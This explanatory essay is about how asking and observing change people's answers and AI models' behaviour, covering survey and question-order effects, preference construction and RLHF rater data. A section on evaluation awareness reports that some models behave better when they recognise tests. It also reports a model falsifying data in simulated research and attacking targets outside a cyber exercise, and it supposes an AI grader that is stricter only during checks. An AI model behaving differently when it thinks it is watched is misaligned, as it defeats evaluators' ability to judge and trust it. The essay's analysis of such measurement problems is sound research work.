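In their review, Rodrigues and colleagues found only one trial whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, a safeguard against reporting only what worked. It used three of Solomon's four groups to study drinking among university students, and it found no effect of asking. Two later large trials, on bowel cancer screening and on organ donation, found none either. But both tested questions about *anticipated regret*, such as whether people would be sorry if they failed to act. Wood and colleagues had found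 an average effect of only 0.08 in studies with such questions, compared with 0.26 in the rest, and suggested that people may find such questions manipulative and resist. The two trials are therefore weaker evidence that plainer questions have no effect.

The effect is probably real but small. An increase from 14 to 16 percent would be impossible to detect in any one person, but a system that asked ten million people such a question would change the behavior of about 200,000 of them.

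### Surveys that nobody meant as persuasion

The best evidence outside the laboratory comes from five field experiments that Zwane, Zinman and colleagues (2011) report in *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates*. They randomly chose which people to survey about health or household finances, then measured the use of a related product without relying on what anyone said. The surveys increased the use of water treatment products in Kenya and the purchase of health insurance in two experiments in the Philippines, but had no detectable effect on borrowing from small lenders in Morocco and India.

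Jed Friedman's *Sometimes a survey interview bequeaths more than the token gift of appreciation*, published by the World Bank, reports that surveyed households in one of the Philippine experiments were 25 percent more likely to take up insurance, even when the offer came several months after the interview. At most six of the interview's hundreds of questions were about insurance, and none asked what people intended to do. The households did not know that anyone was still studying them, so they were probably not performing for an audience, whereas people who know that their answers will train an AI system may be.

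Zwane and colleagues suggest that attention explains the pattern. Families have limited attention, and an interview that touches on illness may remind them of a need they had neglected. People short of money may already be thinking about borrowing, which would explain why asking about it made no difference. This guess fits five results, but the experiments did not measure attention.

In the Kenyan research, frequent surveys about diarrhoea also biased the estimated benefit of cleaner water sources. A likely reason is that households surveyed every two weeks treated more of their water at home, so a cleaner spring would have made less difference. Solomon's design is meant to detect this kind of interaction between measurement and treatment. A learner that repeatedly questions people to find out how well its help is working could bias its own estimate in the same way.

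### When one question changes the answer to the next

Answering one question can change how people answer another seconds later. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans two separate questions, whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the questions in one order and half in the other. Costello and Watts report in *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning* that 76 percent called Gore honest when asked about him first, but 66 percent did when asked about Clinton first.

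Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, propose that people answer a question in four steps. They interpret it, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, form a judgment, and choose a response. An earlier question can interfere at any step, for instance by leaving people thinking of Clinton's troubles when they are asked about Gore. Order can also make a norm relevant, because someone who has just granted a right to one side may feel bound to grant it to the other. Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures*, tested this effect and one other in surveys of 25,640 people in twelve countries, and found each effect in countries that met the conditions they had proposed for it.

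Order effects also seem to follow a numerical rule, which its discoverers call the *QQ equality* (for "quantum question"). Write P_AB(yes, no) for the share of people who answer yes to A and no to B when A comes first, and P_BA for the same shares when B comes first, always listing the answer to A before the answer to B. The rule is

P_AB(yes, yes) + P_AB(no, no) = P_BA(yes, yes) + P_BA(no, no).

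The equation means that the share of people who give the same answer to both questions doesn't depend on which question comes first. In the Gallup poll, asking about Gore first raised the share who called both men honest by about 7 points and lowered the share who called neither honest by about 8. These changes nearly cancelled, so the two sides of the equation differed by only 0.003.

Wang and Busemeyer derived the rule from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum measurement, without claiming that brains are quantum devices. The simplest version represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 and each answer as a direction. The chance of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction. Once the person answers, the arrow points in the direction of that answer. In one example, "yes" to A is at 0 degrees, "yes" to B is at 30, and each "no"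 is at a right angle to its "yes". If the arrow starts at 60 degrees, the chance of a yes to A is 25 percent if A comes first and 62.5 percent if B comes first.

That is a large order effect, but the chance of matching answers is 75 percent in either order. With A first, both answers are yes 18.75 percent of the time and both are no 56.25 percent of the time. With B first, those percentages are reversed.

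The general proof takes one line. Let A and B now stand for the operations that project an arrow onto the two "yes" answers, so that projecting twice is the same as projecting once (AA = A). When A comes first, the chance of matching answers depends on the starting arrow only through

ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA.

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so their order cannot matter, wherever the arrow started. The prediction has no adjustable numbers, so it is unusually easy to refute.

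Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each and on two laboratory experiments. Sixty-six of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and included every available survey that had varied the order of two questions over a decade, so they weren't picked for showing the effect. Together, these 66 showed clear order effects (p = 0.0004) and no significant departure from the equality (p = 0.46). This doesn't prove that the equality is exact, but departures were also small in the studies with the largest order effects. According to the news service Inside Science, the pattern disappeared when a third question came between the two, as the model had predicted.

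### Does the pattern need a quantum-style model?

The equality is weaker evidence for the quantum-style model than it first appears, because much simpler models also produce it. Suppose that 80 percent of people think A is honest and 50 percent think B is, and that one respondent in five repeats their first answer to the second question while everyone else reports a fixed opinion. B's rating rises to 56 percent when B comes second, and A's falls to 74 percent when A comes second. The share of matching answers is the same in both orders, because the repeaters' answers always match and everyone else's match whenever their opinions do. This produces both an order effect and the QQ equality, even though nobody changes their opinion.

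A model this crude always pulls the two ratings together by equal amounts, so it can't fit every survey. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* answers Wang and colleagues with a wider class of models built on repeated choices. Costello and Watts explain the equality with ordinary probability plus random noise and priming, in which one question makes certain thoughts more available for the next. They add that their model accounts for two other regularities in how people judge probabilities that the quantum-style model can't explain.

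The arrow model also makes predictions that fail. It predicts that the chance of saying yes to B after yes to A equals the chance of saying yes to A after yes to B. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) found in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* that most existing data sets violate this and related equations. Versions that represent an answer as a plane of directions, or something larger, avoid this problem but are harder to test.

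Repeated questions raise another difficulty. In the example above, someone who says yes to A, then answers B, has only a 62.5 percent chance of saying yes to A again. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) points out that on many questions people would simply repeat their first answer. *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?* (Busemeyer and Wang, 2017) reports support for the quantum prediction from a test with 325 people on 12 sets of issues. But *Quantum-like cognition and decision making in the light of quantum measurement theory* (Fuyama, Khrennikov and Ozawa, 2025) maintains that the standard kind of quantum measurement can't combine order effects with repeatable answers. It also cites violations of the QQ equality itself in data on how people respond to literature.

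*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (Tull and Ozawa, 2026) shows that a classical model can fit essentially any data from questions asked in sequence, provided that answering may change the person's state. Order effects therefore rule out only models in which answering leaves the person exactly as before. They do show that the first question changed something, but "state" here covers everything about a person that bears on later answers, including the memory of earlier answers. The lazy respondents' state changes in this sense while their opinion of both men stays the same.

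### From changed behaviour to a changed standard

Even a change of opinion about Gore's honesty would be a change of belief, not of standards. The evidence on behaviour is more relevant to standards, but it mostly suggests that people were acting on standards they already had. In the analysis by Wood and colleagues, questions increased healthy and helpful behaviour, and their effect on risky or undesirable behaviour was −0.05, too close to zero to count as a change. A person who flosses more after being asked about flossing very likely already wanted healthy teeth. Rodrigues and colleagues propose comparing questionnaires with plain reminders. If a reminder worked just as well, there would be little reason to think the question had changed what people care about.

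Zwane and colleagues' insurance experiments don't show how the survey affected families' decisions to buy insurance. In Dietrich and List's terms, the risk of illness may already have been among the dimensions that motivated a family, and the survey reminded them that insurance bears on it. Or the risk may have carried no weight in their choices until the interview gave it some. The insurer's records would be the same in either case. The experiments also don't establish whether some families had any view about insurance before the interview.

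A new standard should affect choices that the question never mentioned. Wood and colleagues describe a little evidence on this from shopping. Janiszewski and Chandon found that asking people to predict their purchases in general raised their ratings of how likely they were to buy in general, but not of how likely they were to buy a specific product, and the reverse held for specific predictions. An effect this narrow looks more like practice at one judgment than a change in what people want. A comparable test for the families in the Philippines would be whether the survey also led them to spend more on other protection against illness that no interviewer had mentioned, such as mosquito nets.

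## When being observed or tested changes behaviour

The families in the Philippine insurance experiments did not know that anyone was still studying them, but people who fill in a questionnaire or rate a chatbot's replies usually know someone will look at the result.

Knowing that they are being observed can change people's behaviour even when nobody asks them a question. For example, a nurse may wash their hands more often while an inspector with a clipboard stands in the ward. This differs from the question-behaviour effect, in which people react to the content of a question. Someone who overhears a stranger's question about flossing may go home and floss, even though nobody is checking.

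An experimenter can separate the effect of being asked a question from the effect of being observed by varying them independently. A hospital could ask a random half of its nurses about hand-washing, tell a separately chosen half that someone will count how often they wash, and use soap dispenser data to measure everyone's hand-washing. The distinction matters to a learner because milder wording may reduce a reaction to a question's content, but it won't help if people are reacting to the learner keeping their answers.

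### The Hawthorne studies

In the 1920s, researchers at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago, changed the lighting in some workrooms and recorded how much the workers produced. In the popular textbook version, output rose when the lights got brighter and rose again when they got dimmer, because the workers were responding to the attention. The tendency of people to change their behaviour because they know they are being studied became known as the *Hawthorne effect*.

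Steven Levitt and John List tracked down the original lighting data and reanalysed them in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011), but did not find the famous pattern. The experimenters had tended to change the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed. Output rose the following Monday, but it also rose on Mondays when the lights hadn't been changed. Levitt and List found only a weaker hint of an effect, in that output responded more to the experimenters' changes than to natural changes in daylight.

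In their *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (2014), McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne looked for studies beyond the factory and found 19 designed to measure such effects, nearly all in health research. Most reported some effect, but the studies differed too much for the reviewers to say with any confidence how large it is or when it occurs. Some studies tested the effect of answering questions and others the effect of being watched, so the name "Hawthorne effect" covers both of the reactions that the hospital experiment would separate.

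### Teaching an AI to split money

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Participants responded to offers from other people and from an AI, and the researchers told only some of them that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. People who believed they were training an AI changed their choices to teach it to make fair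 offers, whether or not they could benefit themselves.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this type that the same team had reported a year earlier. Each person responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. The trainers' screens showed a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". In the first experiment, the 110 trainers rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the 103 people in the control group did, but the two groups accepted offers of $4 or more about equally often.

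The trainers might have rejected unfair offers only to earn larger bonuses later, when they expected to play against the AI. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore told 107 people that only others would play against the AI they were training. These people rejected unfair offers about as often as the 127 who expected to play against it themselves, and both groups did so more often than the 101 controls.

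Participants gave up real money when they rejected offers, but very little. Their bonus was 5 percent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round out of 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to give up larger rewards.

This is a close human example of an action that changes what it is meant to reveal. The trainers and the controls saw the same range of offers and played by the same rules, but the trainers knew a learner would use their judgments, and they judged differently.

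Their standard need not have changed as well, at least while they were training. Suppose a responder values $2 at 2 and values seeing a stingy proposer get nothing at 1.5. The responder accepts the $2. If rejecting the offer will also teach an AI to be fairer, and the responder values that at 1, rejecting is worth 2.5 and the responder rejects. The responder cares about money and fairness as much as before, but rejecting has an additional consequence. A learner that overlooks this consequence will attribute all 2.5 to a dislike of unfair offers and infer that the responder would always turn down $2.

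This account does not explain why participants in the 2024 study who had been trainers kept up their changed behaviour when they played again, after the researchers had told them that their responses would not train an AI. The extra 1 disappears once the training is over, so on this account they should have gone back to accepting low offers. Treiman and colleagues interpret the continued behaviour as a habit.

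People can keep rejecting low offers out of habit, without caring more about fairness. But the trainers might have come to care more about fairness by practising it, in which case the 1.5 in the example would have grown. Both explanations predict the same choices when people play the same game again. A different game would help to distinguish them, because a habit specific to the first game would be less likely to carry over than a stronger concern for fairness.

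It is also not certain why the trainers changed their behaviour. In the two 2023 experiments, only the trainers saw a picture of a webcam, which might have made them behave as if someone were watching. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The team had not asked participants for their reasons.

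If the habit lasts, a learner's record of what its trainers accept later becomes accurate, just as the shopping assistant's note "wide" became accurate after its question changed the hiker. The record would still be wrong about people who have never trained an AI. People also don't always use their influence over a system to make it fairer. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut the account down within 16 hours.

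### AI models that recognise tests

Before releasing an AI model, developers put it in staged situations, such as a fictional company where it could deceive somebody, and record what it does. Many recent models can recognise these situations as tests, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. It is easiest to count when a model writes in its chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers, that it appears to be in a test. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls this "verbalized" awareness.

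Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an early prominent case. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model called out its testers or refused to answer about 13 percent of the time, far more often than earlier models. Anthropic reported in the system card, the technical report released with the model, that Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test.

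A lower rate of deception in runs where a model recognises the test doesn't alone show that recognition caused the good behaviour. Suppose one staged situation is obviously artificial and offers little temptation. The model recognises it as a test in 50 of 100 runs and deceives somebody in 2 percent of runs, whether or not it recognises the test. A second situation is realistic and tempting. The model recognises it as a test in 10 of 100 runs and deceives somebody in 20 percent, again regardless of recognition. Across both situations, the deception rate is 5 percent with recognition and about 14 percent without it, although recognition made no difference in either one.

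In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, OpenAI's GPT-5 showed awareness of alignment testing in 14 percent of samples. These samples contained less covert misbehaviour overall, but differences between the test environments explained the link, and Apollo Research found no consistent relationship within single environments. Apollo therefore withdrew its earlier view that the correlation was clear evidence that the model was behaving better because it had recognised the tests.

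Better evidence comes from experiments that alter a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can identify patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept and weaken them while the model runs, a technique called activation steering. When Anthropic weakened patterns related to fake or suspicious content in Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned testing less and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, reports a moderate rise in misbehaviour after a similar intervention. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that removing awareness of testing increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour.

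Steering is imprecise, and a pattern that responds to suspicious content probably does more than detect tests. Still, these results make it likely that recognising a test affects how some models behave. The reason may be fairly innocent, as Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes a model's ethical principles more prominent.

### How often models recognise tests

Whether a model shows signs of knowing it is being tested depends heavily on the test. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had the new model produce that turn while another model simulated the software tools' replies. OpenAI then examined the new model's reasoning for signs of awareness. Apollo Research instead placed the model in six environments designed to reveal deception and sabotage.

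| Model | Setting | Runs showing awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Various models | Original staff sessions | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's environments, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

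The original sessions were real work, so models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. OpenAI also measured how realistic its replays were by having a model guess which of two versions of a session was the original. The model picked Astra's replay as the original 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

In the replays, Astra took 53 percent fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 57 percent when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, so voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though unvoiced awareness still might. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, reports that measurements of the model's internal activity suggested it was considering whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts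 from the main behavioural tests. The notes also show a weakness in counting what models write. Mythos Preview made about 30 percent more comments about testing than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this more to extra refusals and how the model worded them than to a large change in its reasoning about tests.

In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not think that low rates of misbehaviour were much evidence of whether Astra was aligned, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

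Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise, and its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the results exaggerate how it would behave in a real one. The institute doesn't yet know whether it did, and notes that other companies' models have mistaken parts of real environments for simulations before acting outside their scope.

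Evaluation awareness doesn't rise with every release. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found it in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. But the latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz suspects that awareness also lowered the new model's scores on some biology tests, which is possible but hard to establish from scores alone.

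### When the system being tested is the judge

A model that behaves better during a test is like a pupil who behaves better while the teacher is in the room. The teacher's idea of good behaviour doesn't change, and neither does the rule a developer uses to decide whether a model has lied. If s is the standard and b is the behaviour, the score is s(b). Recognising a test changes b, while influencing the evaluator changes s, as when the travel service mentions the sea.

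The two problems have different remedies. A developer whose model recognises tests needs a more representative sample of its behaviour, and can judge that sample by the same standard as before. But if the question about the sea has changed the user's preference, even a perfectly accurate record of everyone's trip wouldn't settle whether to score the trip by the old preference or the new one.

The problems occur together when the system being measured is itself a judge. Developers already use AI models as judges. OpenAI, for example, had one of its models read another's reasoning for signs that it was adjusting its behaviour to suit its overseers. Suppose a developer wants an AI grader to score the answers of an assistant in training, and first checks the grader on answers that experts have already marked. The grader recognises the check and passes only 5 percent of the faulty answers, but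 in ordinary use it passes 20 percent. The assistant then learns from a grader that passes faulty answers four times as often as it did during the check. The grader's behaviour consists of judgments, so when the check changed b, it also changed the s that the assistant would face.

This example is hypothetical, and the rates in the table come from models doing tasks, so they don't show how often graders react this way. Developers could find out more easily than psychologists can with people, because running a test doesn't by itself alter a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer can therefore start the same grader twice from the same state and give it the same answers to grade, once with signs of a check and once without. Nobody could do this with the people who played the ultimatum game, because those who had been trainers carried their new behaviour into the next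 session. Developers lose this advantage if they then train the grader on its responses from the check.

For the grader, the developer clearly also needs to know the standard it applies when it scores the assistant. With people, it is harder to decide which standard matters. Treiman and colleagues treat the trainers' choices as a departure from how they would normally act, which is right if the aim is to predict what people accept in everyday life. But people who know that an AI will learn from their choices may think about what it ought to do, and those choices could be better evidence of how they want it to treat people. For example, someone might accept $2 out of $10 and still think that an AI shouldn't offer anyone so little.

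## When the question creates the preference

Players in the ultimatum game probably had some sense of fairness before anyone told them that an AI would learn from their choices. But people who rate a chatbot's greeting, or say what they would pay for a wine they have never heard of, may have no view until they are asked. Psychologists call a preference that a person forms while being questioned a *constructed preference*.

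Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes the idea that a question can create a preference as a main theme of two decades of research on decisions. Simon and colleagues (2008) trace a popular comparison, that forming preferences is like architecture rather than archaeology, to Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic and to Payne, Bettman and Schkade. An archaeologist may be wrong about the age of a wall, but the wall existed before the dig, whereas an architect draws a plan for a wall that doesn't exist yet.

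### Choosing, pricing and arbitrary numbers

Much of the evidence comes from *preference reversals*. Suppose one lottery ticket gives a 90 percent chance of $10 and another gives a 10 percent chance of $90, so that each is worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer ticket but put a higher price on the riskier one. Someone who prices the safer ticket at $8 and the riskier one at $12, but chooses the safer one, has ranked each above the other within a few minutes.

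Economists assume that people will rank options the same way whether they choose between them or price them, an assumption called *procedure invariance*. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, treat the two methods as equivalent ways of asking what someone wants, and emphasize that the answers differ systematically. If people were merely careless, they would reverse their rankings in both directions about equally often. More likely, setting a price draws attention to the size of a bet's prize because both are sums of money, while choosing leaves more attention for the chance of winning.

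People may have a ranking that one of the two methods distorts. For example, they may prefer the safer ticket but be bad at pricing. Reversals don't rule this out, but anyone who makes this argument has to say which method gets the ranking right, and why. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist at all if different procedures rank the same options differently.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used a method that could not plausibly be informative. They sold computer equipment, wine, chocolates and books, worth between $10 and $100, to business students. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price and said whether they would buy the product at that price. The students also put their own prices on the products.

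The digits are effectively random and say nothing about wine. Yet according to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, students whose numbers were in the lowest fifth priced a 1998 Côtes du Rhône at $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth priced the same bottle at $27.91. (This compares the two extremes. A comparison of the upper and lower halves would probably show a smaller gap.)

Once a student had priced one item, they priced later items in sensible proportion to it. For example, a student with low digits might price an ordinary bottle at $9 and a finer one at $14, while a student with high digits might price them at $28 and $42. Both would pay about 50% more for the finer bottle. A shopkeeper who dealt with only one of them would see a customer with definite tastes. Ariely and colleagues conclude that demand curves, which show how much people buy at each price, need not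 reveal what consumers truly prefer.

### Discovery, alteration and creation

A student's answer of $28 for a bottle can be understood in three ways. On the *discovery* reading, the student already valued the bottle at about $28, and the question revealed this. On the *alteration* reading, the student had valued it at, say, $15, and the high digits raised that value. On the *creation* reading, the student had no value in mind and built one, starting from the digits.

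The effect of the random digits is strong evidence against pure discovery, because if every student had reported a value they already held, the groups' averages would have been about the same. But we can't tell from it whether the digits altered existing values or created new ones. Perhaps they shifted the price given by a student who drank the wine every week and supplied one for a student who never drank wine. The students may still have already had a *ranking* of the bottles, since those with very different digits agree that the finer one is worth more. A single answer can therefore combine an existing ranking with a newly created price.

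Three kinds of evidence help distinguish the readings: whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded, whether it is stable over time, and whether it matches what people choose when nobody is asking.

| Evidence | Discovery | Alteration | Creation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random groups hear different wordings first | Same answers | Answers can differ | Answers can differ |
| Choices made before the question | Fit the answer | Show a pattern that the answer breaks | Show no pattern on this matter |
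| The same question a month later | Same answer | Same answer, if the change lasts | Same answer, if the new preference lasts |
| Choices made afterwards | Fit the answer | Fit the answer, if the change lasts | Fit the answer, if the new preference lasts |

The wording test is the easiest to run, and it works like the travel service's comparison of its two questions. If 70 of 100 hikers choose wide boots after one wording, 50 of another 100 choose them after a different wording, and the gap isn't due to chance, then the wording determined the answer for at least 20 percent of hikers. Equal numbers would not prove that wording made no difference, because it could have moved some hikers toward wide boots and as many away from them.

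Stability over time is weaker evidence than it seems that a preference existed before the question was asked. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* describes a theory that preferences are malleable at first and become "imprinted" after a person's first decision. If that is right, a preference created by the question would also pass later tests of stability. A hiker who says "wide" in March and again in April may have wanted wide boots for years or may be sticking to their March answer.

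Only evidence from before the question, such as old receipts for narrow boots, can show whether the question changed an existing preference or created a new one. Such evidence is scarcest where it is most plausible that the question created the preference.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

The same problem arises in the data that developers use to train AI models. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on the assumption that ratings reflect preferences. They sort ratings into four kinds.

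A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no view, given perhaps to be cooperative. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on several political issues people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. In this scheme, a *constructed preference* is a judgment made on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it carries some information about the person's values. A *measurement artifact* comes from a faulty task or a misreading of it. A *genuine preference* tends to stay the same over time and across wordings, to predict choices and to fit the person's related attitudes.

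Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example, with one person's scores | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
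| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeats the user's message: 47 and 1 | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

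The first person probably had no stable view about the greeting. The reply about Kanye West could seem fair on one occasion and evasive on another, even though the rater may have cared about both fairness and candour throughout.

The counts don't show how common each kind is in the full data, because Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent ratings. The sorting also relied on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a given reply. As they acknowledge, a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

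One test of wording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. It contained three pairs of prompts that, in one researcher's judgment, made the same request in different words. Most ratings changed little with the wording, but a substantial minority changed more. In 281 comparisons within these pairs, the two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 16.7 percent. One person gave a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards the maximum score of 100 and gave a reworded version 0.

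Rater inconsistency can still matter after a developer averages over many raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also report that it shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their detailed results show that the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size and rate the same prompts, the overall average lies midway between theirs, so removing the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points.

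The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Almost any change of panel can flip the verdict on a prompt with ratings near 50, so it would help to know how many verdicts change when a developer removes half of the raters at random.

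The measure of inconsistency raises a further difficulty. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues divided how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by how much that person's ratings varied among prompts picked at random. They did not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. Someone who gives a mild privacy question 10 and a sinister one 90 will therefore look more inconsistent than someone who gives both 90, even if the first person has thought harder about privacy. So although the "inconsistent" raters were more permissive, their ratings may still have reflected preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

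They also accept that training on constructed preferences can be reasonable. If someone picks reply A over reply B in 75 percent of contexts, that is a weak preference, which the usual formula represents as a difference in reward of about 1.1. The formula does worse with non-attitudes because it cannot represent the absence of an opinion. It gives A and B equal rewards whether a rater considers them equally good or has no opinion and clicks at random, since either rater picks A half the time.

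### Preferences that need an example or an explanation

Saracay and colleagues borrow from economics a distinction between three kinds of product feature. People know what they want in a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as somebody asks. They recognize what they want in an *experience feature*, such as a neckline, when they see examples. For a *credence feature*, such as fabric type, they need an explanation before they know what they want.

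To test whether this distinction fits real people, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and consider ten of its features. For each feature, participants could state a preference, say that they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once, and 44 percent asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after reading an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature belonged to the same category for everyone, so an assistant can't tell from the feature alone what kind of help a customer needs.

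It is less clear that the examples created preferences. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, but someone who has just looked at a row of sweaters may write "crew neck" only to fill in the box on the form. To rule out such non-attitudes, they would have had to ask again a week later or watch what people bought. Showing different sweaters to randomly assigned groups would also have tested whether the choice of examples determined the preference.

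Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark with 300 simulated customers, a hundred each for clothes, films and books, all based on real people's records. Each customer starts out aware of only a few of their preferences and talks with an AI assistant for up to five turns. The assistant recommends five items and succeeds if the customer picks the right one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger models, found the right item 94.3 percent of the time when it received every preference at the start, but customers picked the right item only 27.6 percent of the time when it had to help them form their preferences.

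Part of such a fall comes from starting with less information. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0 percent of the time when customers could answer a question about any feature, and 27.7 percent when they needed examples or explanations for some features. For that model, the need to form preferences accounts for the difference of about 29 points. The assistants often described items by features the customer had already mentioned, and none of them volunteered explanations of technical features. When the researchers replaced one older model's item descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent.

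Before the conversation begins, the benchmark fixes the preferences these customers will form. It sets a target, which is the last item the real person bought or rated highly, and the customer's preferred value for every feature is the target's value. If the target is a sweater with a round neck, the customer will come to want a round neck, whichever sweaters the assistant shows. The benchmark therefore assumes discovery, in the sense used above, because examples affect whether the customer can state a preference about necklines but never which one.

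This is a sensible choice for a benchmark, which needs a right answer to score against. It also fits people who would recognize the perfect sweater on sight. But a real customer might come to want a V-neck because an assistant showed them five beautiful ones. The benchmark can't represent that change, so its scores can't show whether an assistant is helping people find what suits them or shaping what they want.

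### Finding criteria by grading

Even people who set out to define a standard often can't do so in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nine professionals who work with language models. The participants used EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks on a model's output and compares the checks with that person's own grades. The suggested task was to have a model list the people, companies and other entities named in 100 tweets.

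The participants needed criteria to grade the lists, but they discovered those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. Participants added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any list that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more of the model's work, they wanted to require only that *most* of the entries be proper nouns.

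The added criteria look like discoveries of existing preferences, since someone may be disposed to object to a mistake they have never imagined. The relaxed rule is harder to interpret. The two participants may have realized that a few stray words did no harm for their purposes, which would also be discovery, or they may have got used to the model's output and lowered their standard to fit it. Participants seem most likely to have formed new preferences in odd cases such as "#Nike". One participant wanted the model to leave out entities that appeared as hashtags, and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. They may well have had no view about this before they saw the lists.

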